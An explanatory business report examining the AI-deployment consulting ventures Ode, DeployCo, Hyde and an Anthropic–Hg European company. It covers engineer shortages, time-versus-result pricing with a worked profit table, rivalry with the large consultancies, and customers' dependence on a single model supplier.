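In October, Blackstone president Jon Gray said Ode could not keep up with demand, which he described as growing almost parabolically, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (2026). He did not say how many customers were waiting. Blackstone part-owns Ode and many of its clients, so Gray had reason to make the business sound popular.

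Other evidence supports the same conclusion, although much of it also comes from people selling these services. Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, called the pipeline of customers immense. Anirudh Sanga, who runs a competitor called Hyde, said demand had roughly doubled each month for three months. That would be about an eightfold rise, possibly from a small base. American Banker reported that nearly three-quarters of banks had increased their investment in AI over the past year, but banks can spend that money on many things besides outside engineers.

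Ode has been growing quickly. An August Wall Street Journal report, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, put its senior engineering team at roughly 160. Its July headcount and the Casper purchase would account for only about 112, so Ode had probably hired many people directly. With three engineers on each project, 160 could serve about 53 customers at once. Gray made his remark two months later, so neither the purchases nor the hiring had ended the shortage.

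To increase the supply of deployment engineers, Anthropic announced a $100 million programme in October to train 10,000 of them by the end of 2027, Le Fil IA reported. That is $10,000 per person, enough for a course but not for years of supervised practice. The engineers will work for Anthropic's customers and partners, so the programme will not directly add to Ode's staff. But if clients learn to maintain their own systems, Ode's senior engineers could move on to the next project sooner.

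### Payment by time or by result

The second constraint is deciding how to charge. The Information reported in November that the private equity firms and AI developers were still working this out. Ode charges most clients a fixed fee but wants more of them to pay for results.

Suppose three engineers work on a system for 60 days, and each costs Ode $1,500 per day, or $270,000 in total. If the client pays by time, at $2,500 per engineer per day, it owes $450,000. If it pays by result, it might owe a quarter of what the system saves in the first year.

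| First-year saving | Client pays by time | Ode's profit | Client pays by result | Ode's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $450,000 | $180,000 | $750,000 | $480,000 |
| $1 million | $450,000 | $180,000 | $250,000 | Loss of $20,000 |
| Nothing | $450,000 | $180,000 | Nothing | Loss of $270,000 |

The client bears the risk that the system won't work if it pays by time, but Ode bears that risk if the client pays by result, and earns more from a success. Ode makes the same profit under both arrangements if the system saves $1.8 million. With a fixed fee, the two share the risk, because Ode loses money if the work takes too long and the client loses money if the finished system is of little use.

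A firm paid by time also earns less from a project when it works faster. If AI coding tools let the same team finish in 30 days, the client would owe only $225,000 if billed by time, but the same amount as before if billed by result. The lost revenue matters less while other customers are waiting, since the engineers can start another paid project at once.

Charging for engineers' time could also capture only a small part of the AI services market, which TPG partner Peter McGoohan expects to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to 赵. At $500,000 a year per engineer, $200 billion of work would require 400,000 engineers, far more than the ventures could gain by buying firms of 12 or 150 people.

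It is hard to agree on what the AI achieved. The wholesaler's cost of checking invoices, for example, could fall simply because a recession reduced orders. The client and Ode would need to measure the cost per invoice, and perhaps exclude savings from other changes made in the same year. Blackstone's staff prefer bonuses based on a division's operating profit, but outside events affect these even more, since profit also depends on prices, wages and sales.

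Hyde sends two engineers to a client for about four weeks and charges a recurring fee for its platform. Nearly half of its contracted revenue depends on results such as car sales targets. Car sales are easy to count, but a dealer could also meet its target because of a discount or a popular new model. The recurring fee gives Hyde some income even when a target is missed or when Hyde and the client disagree about why it was met.

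### Alternatives to buying firms

Anthropic's planned European company with the private equity firm Hg would have offices in London and Berlin and place engineers and consultants inside businesses, according to Stanciuc, who cited the Financial Times. It would mainly serve companies that sell software to other businesses, and other white-collar industries. Anthropic would invest its own money and Hg would invest through the funds it manages, but the report gave no amounts. Both companies declined to comment.

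The sources expected the company to launch by the end of 2026, but as of early December there is no confirmation that it has. Hg already has about 150 AI specialists, roughly as many people as Tomoro, but they are to keep working alongside the new company. The new company would therefore need engineers from elsewhere, and could buy a firm as Ode did.

OpenAI also relies on partners that keep their own staff. 赵 reported that it is putting $150 million into a partner network in which Boston Consulting Group, Bain, Accenture and other consultancies help sell and install its products. That is less than 4% of DeployCo's $4 billion. OpenAI also has an alliance with IBM, which runs a large consulting business.

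Partners can reach many more customers without OpenAI hiring or managing anyone. But OpenAI has less control over the quality of their work, and most large consultancies are free to recommend a competitor's model. A purchase gives the buyer a committed but much smaller team.

### Competition with the consultancies

The ventures depend on some of the companies they compete with. Bain & Company, one of the three consultancies that invested in DeployCo, also belongs to OpenAI's partner network, so it could profit from DeployCo as a shareholder while losing a contract to it. According to Zero G Talent, a recruiter's blog, DeployCo can earn more by doing the installation than OpenAI would earn from model usage alone when another firm does it. Stanciuc notes that technology advice is already a major source of revenue for Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms.

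Both developers say they still need the consultancies. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, called large technology consultancies "central to how Claude reaches large enterprises" in Business Wire's *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone Hellman Friedman and Goldman Sachs*. OpenAI said DeployCo would work alongside its existing consulting partners. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, said turning models into business value required trusted partners.

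The ventures could build the systems while the consultancies help clients reorganise around them. BCG's Vikas Taneja said the consultancies' main strength was managing organisational change. Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran argued that AI developers lack access to boards and senior executives and can't advise them in depth on transforming a business. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI strategy.

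OpenAI's reply and its launch statement both weaken the case for the proposed division. In the statement, OpenAI promised to redesign customers' operations "from the ground up" and presented its private equity partners as experts in managing change. Ode focuses on mid-sized companies, but Casper had worked for Netflix and Pepsi, so that boundary isn't firm either. For now, the shortage of engineers probably leaves enough work for everyone. The consultancies would have more reason to object if the ventures grew large enough to compete for their biggest contracts.

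### Dependence on one supplier

A customer may also find it hard to leave the developer whose engineers built its system. In its launch statement, OpenAI mentioned only its own models and presented DeployCo's closeness to the models' developers as an advantage. That argument is fair if OpenAI's models remain among the best, but it does not address customers' worries about future prices.

Ode's Claude-first rule allows some use of rival models, and most of its clients own their software, so they can ask another firm to maintain or change it. OpenAI has not published equivalent terms for DeployCo. Its reported plan to take part-ownership of some new products suggests that some customers will not own everything DeployCo builds for them.

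A company that owns its AI system still needs a model to run it. Suppose the company pays $20,000 a month to use a model and the developer doubles the price. If a competitor's model costs $20,000 a month and switching requires $150,000 of engineering and testing, the company recovers that cost in seven and a half months. It can switch only if it has the right to change the software, and switching is much safer if it has kept the test cases from the original project.
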